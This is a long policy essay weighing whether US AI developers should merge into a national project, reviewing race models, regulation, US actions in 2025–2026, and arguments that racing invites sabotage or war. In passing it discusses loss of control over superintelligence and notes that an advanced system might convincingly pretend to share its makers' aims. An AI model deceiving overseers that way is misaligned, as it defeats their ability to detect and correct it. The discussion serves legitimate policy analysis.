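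In this example, safety falls more if China speeds up than if it becomes more afraid. If that fear raises enmity to 1 but the gap stays at 0.3, safety is 0.30, still higher than before the merger. The benefit disappears only when the gap shrinks below 0.25. A merger that widened the gap to 0.4 would raise safety to 0.40 even with enmity at 1.

If the American companies trusted each other more, with e = 0.2, the domestic limit would be 0.5 and China would already be the binding constraint. A merger would then help only if it also lengthened the lead.

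Reassuring China could help a good deal, but in the original example only after a merger. Lowering China's enmity to 0.5 would raise the limit it places on the leader's safety to 0.6, but the American rival would still hold that safety to 0.25. With both a merger and lower enmity, safety would reach 0.6. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and forming joint projects. A supporter who relies on their model should therefore want a merger that looks as unthreatening to Beijing as possible, and a project whose stated purpose is to beat China would not fit that aim well.

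### What the model leaves out

Safety takes no time in the model. Each team chooses its level of caution once, and a lead makes it more cautious immediately. In reality, researchers have to discover how to make a system safe, and a lead is useful only if they make progress while it lasts. Fudenberg and Koh account for this time in a model where two companies can race, slow down or pause at any moment. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible once the most capable system gets ahead of it. When the risk is low, both companies race. When it is high, the leader races some distance ahead and then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can occur, depending largely on what each company expects the other to do.

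This weakens the case for a merger somewhat, because two selfish companies can restrain themselves if they are frightened enough, though they may need to be very frightened. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simple race in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. Two safe players have a reason to switch unless unsafe development carries at least about a 52 percent chance of disaster. Fudenberg and Koh also show that, even during a pause, a model already ahead of safety knowledge stays dangerous until that knowledge catches up.

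They reach nearly the opposite conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. If a company can hide its progress until it releases a product, it can build a large lead before its rival responds, which makes abandoning a pause more tempting. The conclusions differ because knowing that a rival is close only adds pressure when each player makes a single choice, but when players can react to each other over several years, seeing that a rival has stopped makes it safe to stop as well. The situation between the United States and China seems closer to the second case, which counts against a national project that hides its work in secure facilities, unless it includes some form of inspection.

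Armstrong and colleagues' model also assumes that each team takes its own precautions and that nothing one team learns makes another safer. A merger would probably help American researchers share safety knowledge, since former rivals could compare results without giving away trade secrets. But it might reduce sharing between the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that racing would make it much harder for the two countries to cooperate on essential safety research, and would encourage secrecy that stifles public debate about the risks.

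The losing team's behaviour also doesn't matter in the model, because only the winner builds anything. The model therefore leaves out the urn argument, and a rival who falls far enough behind becomes harmless. But when people played the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, falling behind led to unsafe development. If governments behave the same way, a longer American lead could make the American project more careful and the Chinese one less so.

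Finally, every disaster in the model comes from a decision to go faster. A team with no rivals would choose s = 1, which eliminates the risk of disaster in the model. But a real project with no rivals and plenty of time could still lose control of its system if its researchers misunderstood how it worked.

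## The case for several developers under government oversight

A government wants the companies that build frontier AI to guard their model weights, test new systems, stop when something goes wrong and supply the armed forces. Some writers think the United States can get most of this through laws and contracts while leaving the companies separate. They agree on little else. Some want a public programme on the scale of the Moon landings, and others want the government to stay out of the industry.

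### A tentative verdict against merging

Davidson and Hadshar lean against a merger, but with little confidence. They are more confident that the answer is very unclear, and they say no one should be very confident that a merger would be good.

Davidson and Hadshar think a merger would gain too little to justify the concentration of power, because the alternative "wouldn't be that bad". Separate companies would race each other, but regulation could curb the worst of it. Each company would need strong security, which the government could provide or require, and a company that expected to earn a fortune from AGI would pay a lot to meet the standard. They also doubt that a merger would do much to keep the United States ahead, since they expect China to respond by speeding up.

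The regulation they have in mind can be strict, such as a rule that no company may train a significantly more capable system without a central body's approval. That would give a single body the power to stop development, which is what attracts some people to a merger.

They also list ways they could be wrong. The government may be able to secure one project well enough but not several. Regulators may fail to slow domestic racing, because good rules are hard to write for such a young field. China may lack the chips to speed up much. Somebody may design a single project with robust limits on its power, though they had seen no convincing design. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they say is lower than many people's estimates.

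Differing estimates of the risk of catastrophe probably explain much of the disagreement about a merger. Suppose a merger would cut that risk by a fifth. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent would expect it to fall by two percentage points, and may well decide that this isn't worth a greater danger of dictatorship. Someone who puts it at 50 percent would expect it to fall by ten points, and could decide that this is worth the danger, even if both people agree about the merger's effects.

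Some people reply that the number of developers will fall to one anyway, so the government may as well design that one properly. Davidson and Hadshar accept that if a merger is coming, it is better to start early on a good version. They don't accept that it is coming. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If building AGI costs $100 billion and brings in $250 billion, two companies could split the revenue equally and each make $25 billion. (This is a little generous, since two competitors would also push prices down and so have less revenue to split.)

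A company could also pull so far ahead during an intelligence explosion that the others no longer mattered. Davidson and Hadshar suggest several ways to prevent this. Outsiders could monitor how the leader trains and uses its systems. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one, or sell rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power. Selling the weights would keep rivals close, but it would also create more places to steal them from, which conflicts with the aim of keeping the technology from China.

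The government will surely want a large role for national security reasons. Davidson and Hadshar point out that it has such a role in the defence industry, where it buys from private contractors.

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of projects matters less than how well they are designed. A single project might be an unchecked monopoly, or it might only train and test the basic models and share them with private companies to adapt and sell. Rules for several projects might waste researchers' time, or they might prevent disasters. Davidson and Hadshar note that a government competent enough to do one of these well could probably do the other well too. This weakens the argument that projects should be merged because Washington is too clumsy to regulate several, since the same officials would have to run or supervise the merged project.

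### When competition makes AI safer

Competition gives companies a reason to cut corners but also some reasons to be careful. Davidson and Hadshar mention three: companies scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research to look more responsible than their competitors, and build safer products where customers want them and can tell the difference.

The scrutiny is probably the most valuable of these, because few people outside the industry have the skill to find a serious fault in a frontier model. Amazon's reported warning about Claude Fable 5 is an example of one company raising a concern about another's safeguards, although Amazon was hosting the model and was not simply a rival. In a country with one developer, most people able to spot such a fault would work for the organisation that made it. Published research is also useful, since competitors can adopt a method whatever its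 inventor's motive for publishing it.

Customers are a weaker safeguard. A bank will notice if an AI system leaks its data or gets its accounts wrong, and can switch suppliers, but it can't tell whether a model still in training will evade its makers' control. Companies may also use the most dangerous systems only for their own research, where no customer sees them. Market pressure should therefore make products more reliable but do little to prevent loss of control. Compulsory audits with published results would help, because customers would then have more than advertising to go on when comparing companies.

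Competition can also undermine a company's restraint. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, OpenAI accepted similar ones within hours. Whichever company was right, a refusal has little effect if the customer can buy from a competitor. Davidson and Hadshar claim only that competition has some good effects, which make a world of several developers less dangerous than a simple picture of a race suggests. They don't claim to know whether those effects outweigh the bad ones.

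### A Moon programme or a free market

In response to the USCC's call for a Manhattan Project, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) proposes a national effort modelled on the Apollo Moon programme. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. Both programmes cost about 0.4 percent of American output a year, which Chessen and Martell put at $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was a secret military effort to build one weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian, and industry found many other uses for its inventions.

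Their programme would have seven aims:

- spread AI through the economy, with local offices to help small businesses, as agricultural extension offices help farmers
- pay for useful civilian applications in education, health care, public services and cyber defence
- fund technical approaches that companies neglect, in case China succeeds with one of them
- invest in safety and security research, including protection against theft
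- build a national store of data, including records of how experts solve hard problems
- expand the energy supply, especially nuclear power
- use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating

Most of this case concerns using AI more than inventing it. Chessen and Martell think the country that applies AI best will gain the most, and that a secret project would hinder this because people don't adopt technology they distrust. They cite nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years but lost the public's trust, partly because people associated it with the bomb. The example only partly supports them, because high construction costs also held nuclear power back.

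The comparison with Apollo is looser than they suggest. They draw on its openness and civilian leadership, but Apollo was also a race against a rival superpower, and one agency, NASA, ran it. They also don't explain who could stop a company from training a dangerous model, though their plan would fund safety research and have the government work with companies to test models for national security threats.

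Adam Thierer wants much less government involvement. In his June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, he rejects both full government ownership and milder forms, such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He thinks markets discover things that no planner could choose in advance, and notes that the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies a few years ago. He argues that a government that owned part of the industry would have to decide which companies and technical approaches to support. Companies would then compete for officials' favour, and new ones would struggle to enter the market. He expects the United States would lose ground to other countries as a result, because private experiment and investment made it a technological leader.

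His best historical example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which used to set American airlines' routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the board, but Kahn concluded that it had become so protective of existing airlines that the government should abolish it, and he worked with Congress to do so. This is good evidence against letting officials decide who may compete. But the government kept regulating aircraft safety after it stopped setting fares, and airlines competed under those rules. The airline case therefore supports competition under strict safety regulation at least as well as it supports leaving companies alone.

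Thierer allows for "generally applicable regulations" and broad taxes. But he counts licensing and extensive reviews among the harms of nationalisation, so he would presumably dislike a rule that companies need approval before a large training run. He also says little about loss of control. His position is consistent if he thinks that risk is negligible, but it doesn't address the main worry of people who want a merger for safety.

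Chessen and Martell would have the government pay for power stations, data and research, while Thierer would leave investment largely to companies. All three agree that a central project would waste an American advantage. *National Security Case for AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt University policy paper, instead favours publicly owned computing, data and models alongside private ones. It would regulate private companies somewhat like public utilities to protect competition and prevent abuses of power. It argues that dependence on a few unregulated "national champions" is itself a risk to national security. A government with its own computers and researchers would at least depend less on the companies for advice on regulating them.

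### What the United States has done

American policy in 2025 and 2026 was closer to this model than to a merger, although oversight was thin. The names of government offices can mislead, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 made "Super Intelligence" the required term for AI throughout the executive branch, according to the Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’*. An office with those words in its name deals with AI in general and isn't necessarily trying to build superintelligence.

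| Measure | What the government gained | Is it a step towards a merger? |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | AI research capacity of its own | A small one, since a later project could build on it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Promises it cannot enforce | No |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | A central office for advice and coordination | Not so far |
| Export packages and "national champions", November 2026 | Discretion over who gets federal help abroad | No, because many companies benefit |
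| Chip export rule, November 2026 | Binding control over more foreign sales | No |
| Equity stakes in AI developers, under discussion | Possibly profits, votes or vetoes | Perhaps, if it held shares in all of them |

Of the government's AI programmes, the Genesis Mission looks most like a national project. In his executive order, Trump compared its urgency and ambition with those of the Manhattan Project and told the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data so that researchers could train AI models for science. The mission doesn't take over the companies' models or stop them from training new ones. The Harrises would have the same department supervise their national project, so the mission might make a merger easier later, but it could just as well give the government enough expertise to regulate separate companies.

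Trump signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. It may be most useful as a draft of a future law, since the companies have already publicly accepted the sort of duties that a law might impose.

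A few days later Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report, until around the end of January 2027. The force would consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI largely as a security matter. But a president can't give an office powers over private companies that Congress hasn't granted to the executive. The force's creation therefore matters less than its report, in which it could recommend that Trump use existing powers, including the Defense Production Act.

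The Justice Department announced a similarly named task force on 5 November. It coordinates AI cases across the department and is the main contact for Clayton's force. *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Bracewell, lists the department task force's six functions. They concern fraud, foreign misuse and other unlawful conduct, and none would require a developer to test a system before training a larger one. The task force is also supposed to advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", which suggests little interest in new rules.

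The administration intended to name more than two dozen "national champions" rather than one, as Stan (2026) relays from the Wall Street Journal in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*. The companies included Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the purpose was to help them sell chips, models and other products abroad in competition with China. The plan grew out of an export programme for which groups of companies had submitted 78 applications by July, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

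Commerce then selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM. The department calls these groups consortia, but their members join to sell products together and don't have to train models together. The selected groups get government support but no guaranteed contract, according to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*.

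The programme gives officials some leverage. Selected groups may get federal loans or other financing, diplomatic help and faster reviews of export licences. The programme excludes Chinese models and requires that at least 51 percent of the hardware by value be American-made and that the models come from companies with majority American ownership. Within those limits, the department chooses largely at its own discretion, without clear scoring criteria, according to a Berlin policy institute cited in Infobae's *Estados Unidos nombrará “campeones nacionales” de la IA a Nvidia, OpenAI* (2026). A company that hopes for help abroad may therefore be less willing to oppose the administration at home. Officials can use this mild form of soft nationalisation while the companies remain separate.

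Equity stakes would give the government more control over AI companies. Thierer cites reports that senior officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about shares or profit-sharing. He also describes how the administration used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. A similar stake in an AI company could let officials interfere with decisions about models. NetChoice, a technology industry group, adds that a government with billions of dollars invested in today's leading developers would have a reason to protect them from new competitors.

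If the government held shares in all the leading companies, it would also gain less from competition among them. An owner of both OpenAI and Anthropic gains little when one takes customers from the other. That could reduce the pressure to rush, but it could also make a merger more attractive to the government as a shareholder.

The government's firmest action concerned chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out a rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It also requires licences for sales to several countries where officials fear that buyers will pass chips on, with an exception for American-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The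 Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the same rule removed a Biden-era export control on model weights. The government had never enforced that control, so removing it changed little in practice. But its removal means that the most forceful American rule of 2026 governs where chips go and does nothing to make companies guard or test the models they train at home.

Only Congress could fill that gap completely, and it hasn't. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require developers of advanced systems to join a Department of Energy testing programme before releasing them, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to study options for governing superintelligence, including nationalisation. The bill would thus start by overseeing separate companies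 and leave merging them as a later option. Like Sanders's ownership bill and the powers Amodei asked for in November 2026, it has not become law.

### Promises and binding rules

The main objection to relying on several developers is that they will break their promises when rivals get close. Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how this happens. In the earlier example, the leader is 0.3 ahead of China and 0.1 ahead of an American follower with an enmity of 0.4. The two American companies promise each other a safety level of 0.33, the limit set by China.

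If the follower keeps its promise, the leader wins, an outcome the follower values at 0.33 × 0.6, or about 0.20. If the follower breaks its promise and lowers its safety to just under 0.23, it wins, which it values at about 0.23. So it breaks the promise, and a leader that expects this cuts its own safety to 0.25. If the follower were 0.2 behind, it would have to lower its safety to 0.13 to win, so it would keep its promise. In this model, a voluntary accord therefore fails when the companies are close, which is when they most need it, and works when they are far apart.

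If the law makes 0.33 the minimum for every American company, the follower can no longer win by being less careful, so the leader can stay at 0.33. A merger led to the same figure in the version where China didn't react. A law may also alarm Beijing less than a merger would, because it doesn't gather American researchers and chips into one state project.

A poorly chosen minimum can be worse than none. If the law required a safety level of 0.5, China could win with a level just under 0.20, and the chance of disaster would be about 80 percent, compared with 75 percent under no rule. A merged project would face the same competition from China but could adjust its precautions itself, whereas a regulator would have to notice that conditions had changed and amend the rule. Regulators can still move quickly when the law lets them. The chip rule took effect the day it was published, with 60 days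 for comments afterwards.

Merging the developers by legislation would require far more of Congress than passing a strict safety law. A supporter of a merger might answer that Congress shows little sign of passing such a law, which is a fair criticism of a plan that depends on one. But a severe accident might persuade Congress to act, and it could then pass a testing law at least as easily as a law to take over the industry.

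Enforcement would still be difficult. Inspectors would need to understand systems that their own developers do not fully understand, and a company might hide a bad result. With several developers, an inspector can ask why one company found a fault that another company says its similar model does not have. A single national project would give inspectors more direct access to the work if its leaders allowed it, but the inspectors would have no other American developer to compare the project with.

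## The case that a national race project would defeat itself

Some opponents of a national project agree with its supporters that superintelligence could let one country dominate all the others, but think this is why trying to build it first would be reckless. *The Manhattan Trap* gives the fullest version of this argument. Katzke and Futerman (2024), from the research group Convergence Analysis and the University of Oxford, published it in December, a few weeks after the USCC called for its Manhattan Project.

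### Two assumptions and three dangers

Katzke and Futerman take two assumptions from the case for racing and ask what else would follow from them, without trying to show that superintelligence is coming.

The argument assumes that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. That would require military capability to leap forward suddenly and superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence. If capability improved gradually, other states could keep up with their own projects or step in before the gap grew too wide. The argument also assumes that states act rationally, understand what superintelligence would mean and care above all about their own survival. Supporters of a race make the same assumption when they say the United States must build superintelligence to protect itself.

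If both assumptions hold, Chinese leaders would see an American project as a threat to China's existence. Nuclear powers avoid war partly because each could retaliate after an attack. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to prioritise weapons that would survive a first strike, so that neither side would be tempted to launch one. Chinese strategists also value mutual vulnerability. A project that might remove China's ability to retaliate would give Beijing a reason to attack American data centres and chip factories before the project was finished. Beijing might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, and judge the risk of a wider war smaller than the risk of waiting.

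Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no reason to hurry. The United States might hide its project, but the electricity, hardware and researchers involved would probably reveal it. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but that would mean a very close race, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

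They dismiss the first escape too quickly. An American official could think that China doesn't understand superintelligence yet but will in two years, and that the United States should use the time. Kuiken's advice to prepare for a surprise is similar. They can answer this only by adding that the project itself would alert China. That seems likely for a programme that Congress debates and funds, and less likely for companies that were building data centres anyway.

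Better security could also provoke an attack. China can keep pace cheaply by copying the project as long as its spies can get in, but if security keeps them out, an attack may be the only way left to stop the project. Katzke and Futerman add that such security probably requires extreme centralisation, which would make the work more vulnerable to a single strike.

This point counts against a merger in particular. In the earlier example about theft, a single project was safer because a thief needs to succeed only once. But a saboteur who wants to halt American progress has to disable every leading developer. With the same invented odds, the saboteur has a 50 percent chance of stopping a single project. If there are three companies and a 33 percent chance of stopping each, the chance of stopping all three is only about 4 percent. The real difference would be smaller, because the companies depend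 on the same suppliers, and a strike on Taiwan's chip factories would hurt them all.

Loss of control is the second danger. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they argue that the racer's assumption, that the system could defeat any army, makes it both more likely and more harmful. Such a system could also defeat its makers' army. To get so far ahead of every other AI system, it would have to improve very quickly, probably through an intelligence explosion. Researchers would then have little time to invent new methods of control, and the old methods might not work on a much more capable system.

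Aschenbrenner starts from a similar expectation and concludes that the United States needs a lead long enough to let it pause. His critics can reply that such a lead is also the kind most likely to frighten China into attacking, and that any lead too short to frighten China would also be too short for a pause.

The third danger is that the few people operating the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China. The United States might then win the race but stop being a liberal democracy. This could happen even if nobody attacks and the system does what its operators want.

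A supporter can avoid much of this argument by giving up the first assumption. If superintelligence brought a large but not decisive advantage, China would have less reason to attack and the system would be less dangerous to its makers. But coming second would then be bearable, and the case for an emergency project would lose most of its urgency.

### Which game the two countries are playing

Someone might accept all three dangers and still want to race because they think China will race whatever the United States does. This treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing regardless of the other's choice, even though both would be better off if both held back. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which a player's best choice is to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races.

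The numbers below rank one country's outcomes in a trust dilemma, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). Its rival faces the same game.

| This country's choice | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. On average, holding back is then worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better when p is more than one half.

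Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes racing alone the best outcome and turns the game into a prisoner's dilemma. Holding back is then worth 1 + 2p and racing is worth 2 + 2p. Racing is better by one point whatever the value of p, so promises from the rival make no difference to the choice.

Katzke and Futerman use more lopsided payoffs: 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint alone. (Their table fits their text only if each cell lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The worse a race would be compared with mutual restraint, the less trust each side needs to hold back.

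Which of the two games applies depends on whether a country would rather be the only one to build superintelligence or have nobody build it. Suppose its leaders value a safe victory at 100, mutual restraint at 60 and any disaster at 0. To win safely, they have to avoid an attack, keep control of the system and preserve their political order. If they have an 85 percent chance of doing each, their chance of doing all three is about 61 percent, and racing alone is slightly better than restraint. Two well-informed officials could easily differ by five points on each estimate, and at 80 percent each, the chance of a safe victory falls to 51 percent and restraint is clearly better.

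Katzke and Futerman claim that a "non-negligible" chance of war, loss of control or political collapse is enough to make both countries prefer restraint, but they don't estimate these odds. Their conclusion follows only if victory has little value in itself. They assume that states merely want to survive, and a state with that aim gains little by dominating a rival that isn't threatening it. But a leader might also want to spread democracy, take Taiwan or secure a place in history, and would then accept more risk. The assumption is fair as a reply to supporters who present the race as self-defence, but much less reliable as a prediction of what Xi Jinping or an American president would do.

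The leaders' beliefs also matter more than the facts. If Chinese officials thought superintelligence would be easy to control, they might prefer racing alone, even if they were badly wrong. One such country is enough to cause a race, because it would race whatever its rival did, and the rival, expecting this, would race too.

### What inspectors would have to see

In a trust dilemma, verification gives each side evidence that the other is holding back, so that neither has to race out of fear. The verification doesn't have to be perfect. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. They think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as extinction, so they build it. To change their minds, an agreement would only have to bring the chance of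 China building it below 10 percent.

Arms control treaties are rare. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whom Katzke and Futerman cite, blame a conflict between transparency and security. Inspectors who see enough to confirm that a country isn't cheating may also see enough to help their own side attack it. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that treaties work best when a technology's military uses look different from its civilian ones and when the technology isn't integrated into the economy and the armed forces.

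Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general fails both tests, but they expect superintelligence to pass them. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and nobody would depend on it before it was built. A country could also train its biggest models well away from the computers that run its military AI, so that inspectors could visit the training site without learning anything about the military systems.

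Their optimism about this seems only partly justified. Satellites can reveal a data centre, but not whether its chips are answering customers' questions or training a more capable model. American companies do both, and they use the models they sell to help build the next ones. Inspectors would therefore need access to the computers or to records of their use. The paper also acknowledges that its case would weaken if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to do it with far fewer chips.

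### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, also expect an American bid for superintelligence to provoke an attack, but they want governments to use that expectation. They are, respectively, the director of the Center for AI Safety, a former chief executive of Google and the head, at the time, of the data company Scale AI. They don't object to competing with China, and they want the United States to make more AI chips at home, buy AI-enabled weapons and attract foreign AI scientists. But they oppose an attempt to gain a monopoly on superintelligence.

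They imagine the USCC's project as a compound in the desert, easy for satellites to spot and for missiles to hit, where many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. China would have reason to stop the project whether or not the Americans kept control of their system. If they kept control, they could dictate terms to Beijing, and if they lost it, everybody might die.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state holds back from an aggressive bid for dominance through AI because it can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The rivals would start with spying. They could then turn to covert sabotage, for example by having an insider tamper with training data or by making chips fail more often. Hendrycks and colleagues model this stage on Stuxnet, the computer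 worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. Further escalation would bring open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, then missiles aimed at data centres, then threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

On this view, putting the computers underground wouldn't help much. Construction could take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal staff could still do damage.

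Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes relations between the leading AI powers, but that governments must maintain it. They want each government to make clear which actions would provoke which response, and to put large data centres far from cities in case they are attacked. They also want governments to improve their cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles to sabotage a rival's project. The threat of sabotage would then give each government leverage to demand inspections of the other's projects. AI systems might do some of the inspecting by reading a developer's code on site and reporting only whether it complied with the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the stand-off will push states towards verification rather than last for decades.

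MAIM works only if foreign governments can penetrate a national project, but Aschenbrenner and the Harrises want one that no foreign government could penetrate. *Superintelligence Strategy* says that even a rumour that a country is fortifying its data centres could alarm its rivals, and that formal agreements not to do so would help keep the peace, much as the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone, which they call dangerously unstable. A well-guarded American project could therefore leave China with no way to stop it except missile strikes.

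### Would a rival really attack?

MAIM and the first danger in *The Manhattan Trap* both depend on a rival willing and able to stop an American project, so the doubts about MAIM apply to that danger too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, discusses these doubts. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over an activity that looks harmless.

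They cite two works from 2025 on this last point: a paper on preventive attack by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND, and Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's essay "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". They also note disagreement about whether cyberattacks would be enough. The contributions they list include one by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who set out to identify what would have to change for MAIM to meet the conditions for deterrence.

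But leaders have risked nuclear war before to prevent a dangerous shift in power, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an attack would be especially likely if a rival's leading systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. An American project would be closest to success at that point, so a few quiet years at the start would be weak evidence that China would leave it alone at the end.

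If the sceptics are right and nobody attacks a national project, it would be safer than *The Manhattan Trap* implies. But a government that doesn't fear sabotage also has one less reason to avoid a reckless race. *Against racing to AGI* argues that even successful deterrence would probably slow AI without stopping it for good, and would bring its own risk of military escalation.

Chinese sabotage could remove most of a national project's lead without stopping the project. If the United States is nine months ahead and a corrupted training run delays it by six, its lead shrinks to three months. American officials might not know whether the cause was an attack or an ordinary fault, since training often goes wrong by itself. Hendrycks and colleagues count this uncertainty as an advantage because a deniable attack causes less diplomatic trouble. But it could also lead officials to blame China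 for an accident and retaliate.

War could also start without anyone planning a preventive strike. Governments can count missiles and aircraft, but they can't easily count AI capability, so Rendall and his co-authors expect the two sides to disagree about who is stronger. A hidden cyberattack could make this worse if one side entered a crisis without knowing its weapons had been compromised. Both sides might then expect to win. A government falling behind might also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

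The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If he is right, there may be no decisive advantage to win. But states that feared a rival might gain one could still be quick to attack in a crisis.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* counts war as one of three risks. Another is that the United States might lose. If China isn't yet racing, which is disputed, an American project could persuade it to start and bring about the Chinese victory it was meant to prevent. The third is loss of control over AI, in which case it wouldn't matter who came first. In a 2023 survey, 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. These answers are little more than educated guesses, but they are far from the standard that the Manhattan Project's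 scientists discussed. As Hendrycks and colleagues recount, some of those scientists feared that the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, and the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

### How a project could fail, or change course

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) examine how a US national project might unfold, from its preparation to its possible outcomes. They work at MIRI, a non-profit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI development. They think such a project is likely enough to need study, but too dangerous to recommend.

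They list seven ways it could fail, in roughly the order they might occur:

1. The United States doesn't have enough of a lead, and China overtakes it.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous capabilities.
3. The project provokes sabotage or war, possibly with Russia as well as China.
4. Progress stalls because the project runs out of computing power or the technology reaches its limits.
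5. The project builds a misaligned system and humans lose control of it.
6. It builds superintelligence but gains no decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Somebody uses the system to seize power, or the government can't bring itself to use it at all.

Not all of these would be catastrophes. The fourth would mostly waste money. The sixth might be more dangerous than it looks, because the United States would have alarmed every other nuclear power and would still be open to retaliation.

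Barnett and Scher also compare the project with three other scenarios. In the table, "lock-in" means harmful conditions that become permanent, such as a stable global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
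| Mutual threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The project rates better than lightly regulated companies on misuse, the same on loss of control, and worse on war and lock-in. These ratings are judgements by people who think superintelligence built soon would escape control by default. Someone who expects control to be fairly easy would rate the project higher. The raters' light-touch scenario is also close to the thin oversight the United States has now. They don't rate a scenario with several companies under a strict licensing law, which Davidson and Hadshar find more attractive than a merger.

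MIRI's researchers do see one way a national project could turn out well. It might discover that its strategy was too dangerous and switch to enforcing a halt. With fewer separate developers, the government would find it easier to stop work at home. The export controls and security measures that had protected the American lead would also keep frontier AI from spreading during a halt, and the project's engineers could build technology to check that other countries had stopped.

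For this to happen, the leaders would have to recognise the danger, which may be difficult if an advanced system can convincingly pretend to share its makers' aims. They would have to give up a programme that had made them powerful. They would also have to persuade other countries to stop, which may be the hardest part. China would be asked to accept a worldwide halt by the government that had just tried to outrun it, and the halt would freeze an American lead. Barnett and Scher treat most of these problems as open research questions, and they would rather build the means of halting first.

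### Agreeing to hold back

*The Manhattan Trap* proposes a treaty against developing superintelligence. The treaty would cover only frontier projects in general-purpose AI, because governments could never police all AI. Separate agreements could deal with drones or cyberweapons. Satellites, outside auditors, whistleblowers and monitoring built into chips would each catch some of the cheating that the others missed. Katzke and Futerman think the treaty would need little enforcement, since neither side would want to restart a race that both feared.

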